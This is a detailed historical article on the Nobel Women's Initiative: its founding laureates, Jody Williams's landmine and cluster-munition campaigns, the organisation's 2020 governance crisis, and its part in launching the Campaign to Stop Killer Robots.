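# The Nobel Women's Initiative: its founding in 2006 and how it took up killer robots

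## The six founders and the campaign against landmines

Six women who had won the Nobel Peace Prize set up the Nobel Women's Initiative in 2006 to support women working for peace, justice and equality. In October 2012 the organisation, based in Ottawa, Canada, was one of seven groups that formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. It became involved largely through its chair, Jody Williams, who had spent most of the 1990s coordinating a campaign against landmines.

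### The founders and their prizes

Two of the six laureates, Betty Williams (no relation to Jody Williams) and Mairead Corrigan (later Corrigan Maguire), shared the prize for 1976. In August of that year, soldiers in Belfast shot an IRA man driving a car, which then hit a mother and her children and killed three of the children. Betty Williams lived nearby and rushed to the scene, and Corrigan was the children's aunt. The Nobel Peace Center's *Women and the Nobel Peace Prize* describes how they built a grassroots movement to end violence between Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland, with marches and local peace groups. Betty Williams died in 2020.

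Rigoberta Menchú Tum, a Maya activist from Guatemala, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1992 for her work for social justice and the rights of indigenous peoples. The Iranian lawyer Shirin Ebadi won in 2003 for defending democracy and human rights, especially those of women and children. Wangari Maathai of Kenya won in 2004. Between 1976 and 2000, her Green Belt Movement planted more than 20 million trees and became a grassroots women's organisation. Critics asked at the time of the award what trees had to do with peace. Maathai died in 2011.

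Jody Williams's 1997 prize is the only one of the six that honoured the banning of a weapon. The Norwegian Nobel Committee divided it equally between Williams and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), the coalition she coordinated (*Press release*, 1997). She had come to the subject from aid work. According to the ICBL's online biography, *Ms. Jody Williams*, she had taught English in Mexico, Britain and Washington, then spent eleven years informing the American public about US policy in Central America, and had run relief projects for a charity working in El Salvador. Among the founders, she had most of the experience of getting a weapons treaty written.

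### From two organisations to a treaty

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that goes off when a person steps on it or comes near. By the early 1990s, tens of millions of them lay in the ground across dozens of countries, many left over from wars that had ended. The first people to want a ban were those dealing with the consequences. In *A Global Ban on Landmines*, Williams (1997) told the governments that had come to sign the treaty that "this work came out of the field," meaning from deminers and the people who fitted survivors with artificial limbs.

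In late 1991, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, whose members had seen what mines did in Vietnam, and the German aid group medico international hired Williams to build a coalition that would press governments for a ban. She was the only staff member. In Democracy Now!'s 2015 interview, *Nobel Peace Prize Laureate Launches Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, she recalled that they called the campaign international because it had one member in Germany and one in the United States. She then approached groups already working on mines. Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights had published the first reports on the weapon's long-term toll on civilians, and the French charity Handicap International was treating amputees. These three groups, the two original members and the British clearance charity Mines Advisory Group formally launched the campaign in October 1992, the date given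 in the Nobel Prize site's biography, *Jody Williams*.

Five years later the coalition had more than 1,000 member organisations in over 60 countries. In an essay for the same site, *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, Williams (1999) explained that it deliberately had no secretariat or central office, so that members had to do the work themselves. They met regularly to agree on plans of action, and each group otherwise took on whatever suited its mandate and its country's politics. A steering committee led the coalition. According to another page on the Nobel site, *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, the committee took in the national campaigns of Afghanistan, Cambodia, Kenya and South Africa in 1996 and 1997, so that countries living with mines had seats beside the Western charities. Williams also disputes a popular story that the campaign owed its success to email. It relied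 on faxes and telephone calls for most of its life, and finished switching to email only well into 1996. Dealings with governments depended mostly on meeting people face to face.

Governments already had a forum for discussing landmines, the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on particularly harmful weapons. Its members act only by consensus, and talks in 1995 and 1996 produced only modest new limits on mines because the states that used them most would not agree to more. By Williams's account, delegates could spend a day changing a comma to a semicolon. Campaigners laid a simulated minefield that diplomats had to walk through to enter the negotiating room, and put up a clock that counted new victims during the talks. Survivors handed over a million signatures.

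The way round the deadlock began on the sidelines of those talks in the spring of 1996, when the campaign invited governments that favoured a ban to identify themselves and meet with it in Geneva. The first meetings were tentative, and some campaigners feared that the governments would take over the effort and weaken it. By the third meeting, in May, Canada had offered to host a strategy conference. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a newsletter history by Global Rift, puts the attendance in Ottawa that October at 50 states and 24 observers. At the close, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them all to come back in fourteen months and sign a finished treaty. Williams wrote that the challenge horrified even the states that sincerely wanted a ban, but that it was hard for them to back out because they had just signed a declaration saying they wanted one.

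Negotiators from 89 countries (Williams's figure, in *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*) finished the text in Oslo in September 1997. Unlike in the CCW process, states came because they supported a ban, no single state could block the outcome, and campaigners were present in the negotiations. When the United States pressed for changes to suit its own policies, the small and middle-sized countries held firm. Williams believed that requiring consensus would have gutted the treaty. She thought the final text was stronger than the original draft, which is rare in arms negotiations.

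In December 122 countries signed what became known as the Mine Ban Treaty. Each member country promises never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, to destroy its stocks within four years and to clear its mined land within ten. The treaty allows no reservations. It entered into force in March 1999. The campaign stayed together, and as the Oslo talks ended, its members handed delegates a plan for the following year's work on making governments comply.

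### Goose, Wareham and the cluster munitions treaty

A photograph from the Oslo conference shows the campaigners Williams, Steve Goose and Mary Wareham working on their response to the draft. All three later campaigned against killer robots.

Goose ran the arms division of Human Rights Watch. In an interview for the Nobel Prize podcast, Smith and Brilliant's *Jody Williams* (2014), Williams says that she and Goose met while working on the mine ban and later married, and that he went on to help lead the coalition against cluster munitions. Wareham was first a researcher for New Zealand's parliament. According to Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham*, she then assisted Williams at the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation in 1996 and 1997, and spent the next eight years at Human Rights Watch coordinating Landmine Monitor, the campaign's yearly report on whether states were keeping to the treaty.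 Williams was the report's senior editor for much of that time. From 2006 to 2008 Wareham was advocacy director of Oxfam New Zealand, where she worked on the cluster munitions treaty, and then she returned to Human Rights Watch. In March 2008 Williams, Goose and Wareham published a book together, *Banning Landmines*, on the treaty and its wider influence.

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many smaller bomblets over a wide area. Some of the bomblets fail to explode and remain dangerous, much as mines do. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which the clearance charity MAG (2026) describes as inspired by the mine ban, came about in a similar way. CCW members failed to agree on a ban, so Norway called together the states that wanted one, and a coalition of campaign groups worked alongside them. The treaty went further than the mine ban on help for survivors, setting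 out in detail what members owe them. More importantly, it showed that the method could work again with a different host government and different people coordinating the coalition, which made it harder to attribute the 1997 result to Axworthy's gamble or Williams's energy.

By then campaigners were calling this kind of work humanitarian disarmament, meaning efforts to ban or limit weapons because of the harm they do to people, usually led by civil-society coalitions and sympathetic states. Williams explains it as the idea that the military and politicians should not be left to decide alone which weapons are acceptable.

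### Why Williams thinks it worked

Asked in 2014 how she brings coalitions together, Williams said that in her experience ego and "turf" keep organisations apart, even charities. The landmine campaign was lucky because no group had turf to defend when it started. Some groups were clearing mines and others were documenting injuries, but none was organising political action for a ban, so none stood to lose anything by joining. She admits that she saw this only afterwards. She contrasts the campaign with nuclear disarmament, where in her view older groups had spent decades gently nudging governments and could not bring themselves to try anything else.

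She also told Smith and Brilliant that the idea that one person changes the world is a myth, and a harmful one, because it persuades everybody else that they could never do the same. But she does call herself a leader, with a particular skill for helping coalitions form and "work fairly well together".

Other accounts make Williams more central. The Nobel Women's Initiative's *Jody Williams*, a profile on the organisation's website, says that "as its sole staff member" she played a pivotal role in the campaign's growth from two organisations to over 1,300. "Sole staff member" fits the first months better than the last, because Wareham was assisting her by 1996. The ICBL's biography calls her a chief strategist and spokesperson. These descriptions are compatible with her own, since one person can start a coalition that needs hundreds of others to succeed. But most of the inside history comes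 from Williams or from organisations she helped to lead, so it probably gives campaigners somewhat more weight than a foreign ministry's history would. The Nobel Committee was a little more reserved, crediting the treaty "to a considerable extent" to Williams and the campaign. Williams wrote in 1999 that the treaty would have remained a utopian dream without governments willing to negotiate, and she thought the end of the Cold War had given such governments more room to act.

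### Who stayed out, and who has left

The United States, China and Russia never joined the treaty, but for years this seemed to matter less than one might expect. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that the United States argued that it needed mines on the Korean peninsula, but produced no new ones, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until 2024. Campaigners could fairly say that the treaty had made the weapon shameful even for countries outside it. Members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

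Russia's invasion of Ukraine has weakened that case. Russia has used mines widely there. In late 2024 the Biden administration agreed to send American mines to Ukraine, and in December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the limits on where American forces may use them. Between June and August 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave formal notice that they were leaving the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Each withdrawal took effect six months after notice, in December 2025 for the Baltic states and on 20 February 2026 for Poland, the last to leave. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture mines again.

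A member may not withdraw from the treaty while it is fighting a war, so in July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and the other members rejected Ukraine's declaration at their meeting that December.

Landmine Monitor (2025) lists 166 members of the treaty. After five countries left and Lebanon joined, membership is now 162, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report. It also reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84% of them civilians. Most members have stayed in the treaty, and many objected to the exits. But the five that left all border or lie near a hostile power that never joined, and any treaty on autonomous weapons made without the major military powers would face the same strain.

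### Autonomous weapons, armed drones and the CCW

Once activated, a fully autonomous weapon, or killer robot, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call it a lethal autonomous weapons system. It could fly, drive or swim, and could operate in a swarm that a commander would release and then no longer direct.

An armed drone falls outside the definition because, although it can fly long distances by itself, somebody at a base watches a screen, decides whom to attack and fires the missile. Williams explained the distinction to Democracy Now! by asking listeners to imagine the same aircraft programmed to take off, select a room full of people as its target and blow it up, with nobody involved after launch. She asked whether the programmer or the company that built it would then be accountable. She also has moral objections to armed drones.

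Like an autonomous weapon, a landmine kills without a person choosing the victim. Williams said that you plant mines, walk away and "don't care who they kill". But a mine stays where a soldier laid it and the victim sets it off, whereas an autonomous weapon would search for targets and select them using sensors and software.

When campaigners took up the subject in 2012, they wanted a preemptive ban, agreed before a weapon is in general use. CCW members had set a precedent in 1995 by adopting a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. But campaigners lacked much of what had moved governments to act on landmines, because a future weapon had no survivors to address diplomats and no casualties to count. There was also more money at stake. Williams observed in 2014 that mines were cheap and old, while robotic weapons were worth billions of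 dollars to the companies developing them.

The CCW, where states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, is a framework treaty from 1980. Its general rules apply to all members, and separate protocols cover particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members, which meet in Geneva, now number 128 and include the large military powers that stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty. It still works by consensus. In November 2026, an overwhelming majority of the states present wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but Russia objected, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the talks will instead continue until 2028 without a mandate to negotiate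 a treaty.

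## How the initiative was founded and how it is run

### Tea in Nairobi

The initiative traces its origin to a conversation over tea in Nairobi in 2004 between Jody Williams, Shirin Ebadi and Wangari Maathai. They wondered what would happen if the seven living women with the Nobel Peace Prize worked together to support activists for peace and women's rights. The initiative tells this story in *Gratitude to Liz Bernstein for 15 years of leadership* (2021), a farewell to its first executive director. The count of seven includes Maathai, and the Norwegian Nobel Committee announced her prize that October, so the three probably met in the last months of the year. A photograph of them at tea appears in *In Crisis We Gather* (2026), the initiative's report on a later gathering in Nairobi.

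Other accounts give Williams a larger role. According to *Nobel Women's Initiative*, a page by the organisers of the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, a yearly conference in Germany, she approached the other women and persuaded them to pool their political influence. The Skoll Foundation, which funds social entrepreneurs, credits Williams and Ebadi. These accounts are mostly compatible, since three people could have had the idea and Williams could then have recruited the rest, work she had done professionally in the 1990s. The initiative's biographies of its current members also fit the Nairobi story, since they describe Williams and Ebadi as co-founders but not Rigoberta Menchú Tum, although she was one of the six.

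Liz Bernstein, who had succeeded Williams as coordinator of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, did much of the work of setting up the initiative. Two of the people who did most to start it therefore came from the same disarmament campaign, though its purpose was much broader than that campaign's.

The seventh living laureate was Aung San Suu Kyi, the Burmese opposition leader who won in 1991. She did not take part because Burma's military government was holding her under house arrest. She became an honorary member in 2011, the year after her release, according to *Nobel Women's Initiative*, a page by Germany's feminist Gunda Werner Institute. She is no longer on the list of members. In February 2018, when Suu Kyi was leading Burma's civilian government, the initiative sent a delegation to Bangladesh to meet Rohingya women who had fled attacks by Burma's army.

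### How the laureates lend their prize

Women who run local peace groups often understand a conflict well, but many of them cannot get ministers to meet them or reporters to quote them. Nobel laureates usually can, so the initiative uses its laureates' access to help local groups reach these people, and its best-known way of doing this is through delegations.

*Strategic Directions 2023-2027*, the initiative's current plan, describes what every delegation involves. The laureates listen to women in the place they are visiting. They then take local activists to see the authorities, up to the head of state, and use the press interest in their visit to get the women's accounts into national and foreign media. Human rights experts, journalists, artists and donors usually travel with them. The plan includes an account by the writer Laura Carlsen of how a 2017 delegation to Guatemala and Honduras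 passed women there "the Nobel mic". National reporters followed the laureates everywhere, she wrote, and many who worked for outlets that normally ignored or maligned women's movements now had to report what those movements were saying.

The method clearly attracts attention, but it is harder to tell whether it changes what governments do. The initiative says its delegations make local partners more visible and advance their demands, yet the plan gives no example of a government decision that resulted from a delegation. Reporters also tend to leave when the laureates do. The initiative seems aware of this, since it promises better follow-up after delegations.

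It also brings activists together at conferences, and held six between 2007 and 2017, one every two years. Since 2012 its Sister-to-Sister mentoring programme has taught young activists leadership and media skills. The programme had been online for five years when its participants and alumni met in Nairobi in March 2026, with guests from more than 35 countries. Ebadi, Leymah Gbowee of Liberia and Oleksandra Matviichuk of Ukraine led the gathering. Participants visited the UN offices, met Kenya's chief justice, Martha Koome, and attended a reception at the Norwegian ambassador's residence.

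The initiative issues many joint statements, which are the easiest way for its members to use the prestige of the Nobel Prize. In May 2026 it publicised an appeal by 113 Nobel laureates for the release of political prisoners in Iran, including Narges Mohammadi, a member of the initiative.

The earliest activity in the initiative's *Highlights of our Work*, an online list that goes back to 2006, is a "High Level Mission to Darfur" in February 2007. That month Jody Williams, one of the initiative's founders, led a UN Human Rights Council mission of the same name to investigate abuses in the Sudanese region. Sudan refused to let the team in. If this is the mission on the list, as seems likely, the initiative counted Williams's UN appointment as its own work and did not clearly separate its activities from hers, even at the start.

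### Why a women's organisation cares about weapons

The initiative organised its first conference alone, in Galway, Ireland, in May 2007. The conference, *Women Redefining Peace in the Middle East and Beyond*, brought together 80 experts from 40 countries and six laureates. They discussed how violence against women in public life, including war, is connected to violence against them in private. According to the initiative's *First International Conference*, the organisers started from the view that women are not passive victims of conflict and have often responded to it with resilience and nonviolent creativity.

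The initiative has since developed this into a general argument about militarism, by which it means the habit of relying on armed force for security. Governments spent more than $2 trillion on their militaries in 2022 while schools and health care were short of money. War drives people from their homes and damages the environment, and women suffer much of the harm while men make most of the decisions. More equal societies tend to be more peaceful, and peace agreements tend to last longer when women have helped to negotiate them. The initiative therefore sees disarmament and women's rights as parts of the same cause, and believes peace requires more than the end of fighting. Tawakkol Karman of Yemen, who won the prize in 2011, has said that peace also means stopping "oppression and injustice".

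Some of the evidence is weaker than the initiative suggests. Rich and stable countries tend to be both more equal and more peaceful, so the correlation does not prove that equality brings peace. The initiative also cites the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan for the claim that nonviolent movements are nearly twice as successful as violent ones "in achieving peace". Their research measured whether movements reached their own political goals, such as bringing down a government, not whether they brought peace. But the initiative's argument does not depend entirely on these findings, because someone can object to military spending, or to leaving women out of peace talks, without believing that equality prevents wars.

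### Offices, staff and money

An early contact page, the Anglican Church of Canada's *Nobel Women's Initiative*, lists an office at the University of Houston's Graduate College of Social Work, where Williams taught. The initiative's main office has long been in Ottawa, and it stayed there in 2022 when the organisation appointed a director who lives in Geneva.

Until 2021 the laureates formed the board, and by the end Williams and Gbowee co-chaired it. The laureates, whose fame was the organisation's main asset, were therefore also responsible for overseeing how it treated its employees. They lived in different countries and had their own causes, and some had their own foundations, so Bernstein and her colleagues in Ottawa probably had a great deal of discretion.

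The initiative had five staff in early 2023 and hoped to have ten within five years. It expected its annual spending to rise from $1.5 million in 2023 to $2.5 million in 2027, for a total of about $10 million over those five years.

The initiative relies unusually heavily on individual donors for a group that works on international politics. They have supplied an average of 42% of its operating budget since 2010. The most committed belong to its Philanthropy Circle, whose members each pledge $25,000 to $100,000 a year for at least three years. Members hold an annual retreat and join the laureates' delegations and conferences, so the prize helps the initiative attract donors as well as press coverage. The rest of the budget comes from foundations, governments and other institutions. The initiative's *Individual and institutional donors* lists the Oak Foundation and a fund at the Swiss Philanthropy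 Foundation.

### The resignations of 2020 and the external review

In July 2020 five employees and two of the initiative's main consultants resigned together. In their letter they called for "profound organisational reforms" and an end to "embedded patriarchal practices". They wrote that they had taken their concerns to every level of the leadership and proposed solutions. In response, they said, there had been attempts "to devalue and diminish our voices". They said they were speaking out to protect future staff and women activists.

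In August, 34 former employees, consultants and interns signed a letter supporting them. Many of the signatories had raised concerns over the years about their own or colleagues' well-being, and they said that some who did so "faced repercussions". They wrote that the leadership had taken some action at the time but had not changed the organisation's culture or structure. Thirty-four is a large number of former colleagues for such a small group, which makes the resignations hard to explain as the result of one bad summer or a clash of personalities.

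The five laureates then leading the initiative replied that they were "profoundly shaken and saddened" (Oppenheim, 2020, *Nobel Women's Initiative leaders 'profoundly shaken' as seven staff step down*, the Independent). They said they had known of "organisational challenges" but regretted not seeing how deeply these affected the staff. They promised an external review and an overhaul of leadership, governance and employment practices.

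The initiative did not commission the review until December 2020, when it hired Community Resource Exchange, a New York consultancy for non-profit organisations. It also parted with its two co-executive directors that month, according to its *Welcome Tania Principe, Interim Executive Director* (2021). Bernstein was evidently one of them. In January the laureates published their tribute to her, calling her "fiercely principled and driven" and thanking her for fifteen years of work. They did not mention the resignations or include any comment from Bernstein.

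The consultants called their report *Reckoning and Repair as a Feminist Effort*, and the initiative released it on 12 August 2021. In questions and answers about the changes, the Nobel Women's Initiative listed the five themes that the consultants had identified:

- a toxic, top-down and patriarchal culture
- emotional, psychological and racially charged harm to staff
- constant insecurity over jobs and pay
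- weak infrastructure
- inconsistent and conflicting values among the board and leadership

The report made 15 recommendations, and the first was "believe the women".

The leaders did not dispute any of this in public. In *Findings of the Independent External Review*, Williams and Gbowee apologised for failing to hear and respond properly to people who had come to them, which was the main complaint in the resignation letter. They said it had taken the resignations "to wake us up", and that in creating the organisation they had not looked beyond the hierarchical systems they knew. This is a little surprising from Williams, because the landmine campaign had been so loosely organised. But a coalition of independent groups can work that way more easily than an office with a payroll, so her experience of the campaign may have prepared her poorly for managing staff.

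The laureates gave up their seats and appointed an interim board of four to make decisions. Aruna Rao, a specialist in gender equality and organisational change, chaired it. The other members were Roberta Clarke, a lawyer who had led several UN Women offices; Dildar Kaya, who worked for a charity in Iraqi Kurdistan; and Sarah Jewell. The initiative's *Media Release* (2021) described the new board as independent, but Jewell was executive director of a foundation established by Gbowee, one of the departing co-chairs. In *Message from the Interim Board of the Nobel Women's Initiative*, Rao, Clarke and colleagues (2021) invited anyone the organisation had harmed to contact them and promised to report on progress within six months.

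A permanent board followed in June 2022, with Rao still as chair. Kaya also stayed on, but Jewell left. None of the five members was a laureate. This was the most important change to come out of the crisis, because employees with a complaint about the leadership no longer had to take it to the laureates.

### Members, leaders and plans in 2026

The laureates still speak for the initiative, which describes itself as "led by" them. Under the current plan, they define its mission together with the board and staff. There are now nine laureates, up from six.

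| Laureate | Nobel Prize | Place in the initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Betty Williams | Peace, 1976 | Founder, died in 2020 |
| Mairead Corrigan Maguire | Peace, 1976 | Founder, no longer among its leaders by August 2020 |
| Aung San Suu Kyi | Peace, 1991 | Honorary member from 2011, no longer listed |
| Rigoberta Menchú Tum | Peace, 1992 | Founder and current member |
| Jody Williams | Peace, 1997 | Founder and current member |
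| Shirin Ebadi | Peace, 2003 | Founder and current member |
| Wangari Maathai | Peace, 2004 | Founder, died in 2011 |
| Leymah Gbowee | Peace, 2011 | Joined in 2012 |
| Tawakkol Karman | Peace, 2011 | Joined in 2012 |
| Maria Ressa | Peace, 2021 | Joined in 2023 |
| Narges Mohammadi | Peace, 2023 | Joined in 2023 |
| Oleksandra Matviichuk | Peace, 2022, through her organisation | Member by October 2025 |
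| Olga Tokarczuk | Literature, 2018 | Joined in September 2026 |

The last two names extend the original idea of who could be a member. Matviichuk heads the Center for Civil Liberties, a Ukrainian human rights group, and the 2022 prize went to the group, not to her personally. Tokarczuk, a Polish novelist, is the first member whose prize was not for peace. The initiative had said in its 2023 plan that it would explore inviting women with other Nobel prizes. Williams welcomed Tokarczuk in *Nobel Prize in Literature laureate Olga Tokarczuk Joins NWI* (2026), saying that people who cling to power fear writers and journalists as well as activists. Several women with the peace prize are not members, including Malala Yousafzai, Nadia Murad and María Corina Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader who won in 2025. Navi Pillay, the South African jurist who won in October 2026, had not joined by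 the end of that month.

Maria Butler has been executive director since 2022. She came from the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, where she had worked for twelve years. Clarke, who served on the interim board, now chairs the permanent board.

Under its 2023-2027 plan, the initiative aims to strengthen women's peace movements, get decision-makers to act on what women activists ask for, and have those activists quoted more often in the news. For the third aim, it keeps a database of women experts, InterviewHer, which it promotes to reporters. The plan mentions disarmament once, in a list of causes to advocate that also covers climate change and the inclusion of women in peace talks. It does not mention autonomous weapons, and no title on the initiative's list of highlights mentions them or landmines.

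The initiative has recently given more attention to artificial intelligence. In June 2026 it invited applications for a Sister-to-Sister programme on the theme "Peace in the Age of AI", according to the Human Rights Defenders blog's *Call for Applications to Sister-to-Sister Program 2026* (2026). In October it published an open letter to Nobel laureates with the same title.

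## From an article on drones to a new coalition, 2011 to 2013

### "Borderless Battlefield"

In the spring of 2011, Jody Williams published *Borderless Battlefield*, a long article about American drone strikes, in the *International Journal of Intelligence Ethics*. Near the end, she called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

The United States was then running two drone programmes. The military flew drones openly in Afghanistan and Iraq, while the CIA flew them covertly, mostly in Pakistan, and would not say whom it had killed. Williams cited the New America Foundation, a Washington research group, which had counted 222 strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and January 2011, more than half of them in 2010. The foundation estimated that the strikes had killed between 1,374 and 2,189 people and that about a fifth of the dead were not militants. Williams argued that international law gives no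 right to kill without warning outside an armed conflict. She added that CIA officers are not lawful combatants and so may not take part in the fighting.

Williams turned to autonomy in a section called "When There's NO Man in the Loop", which fills about two of the article's 26 pages. The "loop" is the series of decisions from finding a target to firing at it. Officers and researchers at a Harvard meeting in 2008 had described the US military as "on the cusp of a revolution" in robotic warfare, and Williams thought hardly anyone outside the military was discussing where that would lead.

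Not all of Williams's arguments about drones apply equally well to autonomous weapons. She feared that distance makes killing easier for a drone pilot, who can kill somebody in Afghanistan from Nevada and then drive home to dinner. She wrote that autonomous robots would separate people from killing even further. They would, but they have no pilot who could grow callous, so the worry has to be about the commanders and politicians who send them out. Williams also quoted at length Edward Barrett, who taught ethics at the US Naval Academy and had told Congress that unmanned weapons might encourage unjust wars by making war cheaper. But his point applies equally to drones, which she did not propose to ban.

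Her argument about accountability changes more. In the CIA programme somebody chose each target, and the government kept that person's name and reasons secret. Publishing them would solve much of the problem, but it would not help with a weapon that chose its own targets, because there might be nobody to name. Williams saw this and asked whether a robot that committed a war crime would go before a military tribunal, but she did not pursue the question.

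Most of her evidence about industry pressure and an arms race also came from drones. The Pentagon's yearly budget for developing and buying them had risen from $1.7 billion to $4.5 billion in four years, more than forty other countries were acquiring or working on them, and manufacturers wanted looser export rules. Such a fast-growing market makes it plausible that companies would go on to sell more autonomous drones, but it does not show that anybody was close to building a weapon that needed no operator.

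Williams's case against autonomy itself was quite short. She wrote that nobody could fully predict how autonomous robots would behave, that it was unclear what law would govern them, and that soldiers might end up servicing machines. Barrett wanted officials to be better informed and more closely monitored. Williams thought this did not go far enough for autonomous weapons: "Such weapons should be banned outright." In her conclusion, she repeated the demand and added that the ban had to come before the weapons reached the world market. She called most urgently for a public debate, and did not say who should negotiate the ban or how. She did not mention landmines in the main text.

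### Williams's recollections of 2013 and 2014

Williams told campaigners in London in April 2013 that learning about the weapons while writing the article had left her "completely horrified" and terrified. It made her determined to talk to other organisations about a campaign like the one against landmines. She already had some "likely suspects" in mind (Wareham, 2013, *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*).

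Williams gave a fuller version in the 2014 podcast interview *Jody Williams*. She went into her kitchen and started talking about killer robots with her husband, Steve Goose, who ran the arms division of Human Rights Watch. She told him that they scared her more than nuclear weapons, which startled her because she had grown up practising sheltering under a school desk from a nuclear attack, and as a child had wanted her family to build a bomb shelter in the backyard. She then set about convincing Goose that they should bring together groups they knew from earlier campaigns and form a steering committee. She acknowledged that some organisations had already made statements, but said that nobody was bringing people together.

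The two accounts agree, but neither gives a date for the conversation or the first calls. Much of the article is about events of 2010, some of them described as if the year were not yet over, so Williams probably learned about autonomous weapons that year. The groups did not meet until October 2012. If she spoke to Goose while still researching the article, persuading Human Rights Watch and the others took well over a year.

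Mary Wareham, Goose's colleague, remembers it somewhat differently. In an interview with the writers' group Collective 20 in about 2020, she said that autonomous weapons had been on the arms division's list of concerns for years, but that it had lacked the time and money to work on them. In 2011 she and her colleagues were watching developments "with growing horror" and realised that they had to act. She moved from New Zealand to the United States in 2012. She called Williams "a key proponent" of the campaign, but did not say that Williams had brought the subject to Human Rights Watch. Both women could be right. The subject may have been on the list for years until Williams, who was married to the division's director, insisted on it.

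### Seven groups in New York

Representatives of seven organisations met in New York on 19 October 2012 to discuss working together, and agreed to form a steering committee. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots gave the date in its launch statement of April 2013, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, and named the seven organisations in *Our first year of campaigning* (2013).

| Founding group | Earlier disarmament work | Earlier work on robotic weapons |
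|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | Landmines, cluster munitions, blinding lasers | Research for a report, under way by September 2012 |
| Article 36 (UK) | Its director had coordinated the coalition against cluster munitions | Called for a ban in March 2012 |
| IKV Pax Christi (Netherlands) | Co-founded the coalition against cluster munitions | Published a report on drones and robots in May 2011 |
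| Mines Action Canada | Landmines, cluster munitions | None listed at the launch |
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control | None before its founding | Founded in 2009 to work on military robots |
| Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction | None listed at the launch |
| Nobel Women's Initiative | Williams's work on landmines | Williams's 2011 article |

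The first four groups, or their leaders, had all worked against landmines or cluster munitions, as had Williams at the initiative. This fits her description of turning to groups she and Goose already knew, but it fits equally well with Goose or Wareham having made most of the calls, since they knew the same people.

The earliest dated account in which Williams discusses the coalition is Democracy Now!'s *Killer Robots* (2012), from the week of 19 November, a month after the meeting. It introduced her as chair of the Nobel Women's Initiative and interviewed her with Goose. She said that "we" were "already working to bring together organizations to create a steering committee", and named Human Rights Watch and the initiative among the organisations willing to oppose the weapons. She spoke of the committee as not yet formed, although according to the campaign's later account the seven had already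 agreed to form it. They had probably agreed in principle and were still recruiting. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) joined in December, according to WILPF's *The Campaign to Fight Killer Robots* (2013). The Association for Aid and Relief, Japan, which had helped persuade its government to ban landmines, also joined, bringing the steering committee to nine.

### "Losing Humanity" and the Pentagon's directive

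On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*. The 50-page report was the first detailed study of the weapons by a non-governmental organisation, and called for a treaty and national laws to ban them in advance.

The report placed weapons with a person "on the loop" between remotely operated drones and weapons that act without any human input. These weapons can pick targets and fire by themselves while somebody watches and can stop them. Human Rights Watch counted a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that it made no real difference. This matters because Williams's phrase "no man in the loop" could suggest that any human supervisor would be enough. Goose told Democracy Now! that people were unlikely to override a machine's decision even when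 they could.

The report mainly argued that autonomous weapons would probably fail two tests under the laws of war in most present-day fighting, because the tests require human judgment. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and they must call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Williams had hardly touched this argument in 2011. The report also raised the same problem of accountability as she had, and warned that robots would feel no compassion, so a dictator could use them on a population that human soldiers might refuse to shoot.

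The argument about distinction would weaken if a machine could one day identify civilians more reliably than a frightened soldier. Democracy Now! put a version of this objection to Williams with a clip in which Tom Standage of *The Economist* suggested that designers could program robot soldiers not to commit war crimes. She replied that robots cannot feel empathy, and that Americans would go to war more easily if their own soldiers faced no danger. Both answers would still apply if machines became better at recognising targets, but she did not show that robots would commit more war crimes than soldiers do.

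Two days after the report came out, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its first public policy on autonomy in weapons and the first by any government on fully autonomous ones. Human Rights Watch (2013) explained that, for up to ten years, the directive generally allowed the department to develop or use fully autonomous systems only if they applied non-lethal force. Senior officials could waive this limit. Human Rights Watch called the directive in effect the world's first moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons.

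That reading was generous, because a rule that senior officials can waive is closer to an approval procedure than to a ban. Wareham later told Collective 20 that people had misinterpreted the directive ever since, and that it restricts use but allows development. She also said that Human Rights Watch had "some inkling" of the directive before publishing its report, so the Pentagon was evidently not responding to *Losing Humanity*. Still, the directive was useful to campaigners. Goose used it at the London conference to point out that even the country they worried about most had hesitated.

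### The launch in London

The campaign held its formal public launch in London on 23 April 2013, the day after about 65 campaigners from 30 organisations met at Amnesty International's British offices.

Williams spoke first in the opening session, ahead of Goose and the roboticist Noel Sharkey. She said the landmine campaign had held its first conference in London twenty years earlier, when people called a ban impossible. People were now calling autonomous weapons inevitable, which she thought would be true only if everybody did nothing. She expected the work to be harder than banning landmines and wanted it to open a wider discussion about war, including whether governments could spend the money on something better than weapons. Her point about spending is close to the initiative's general view of militarism, though she did not present it as the organisation's position.

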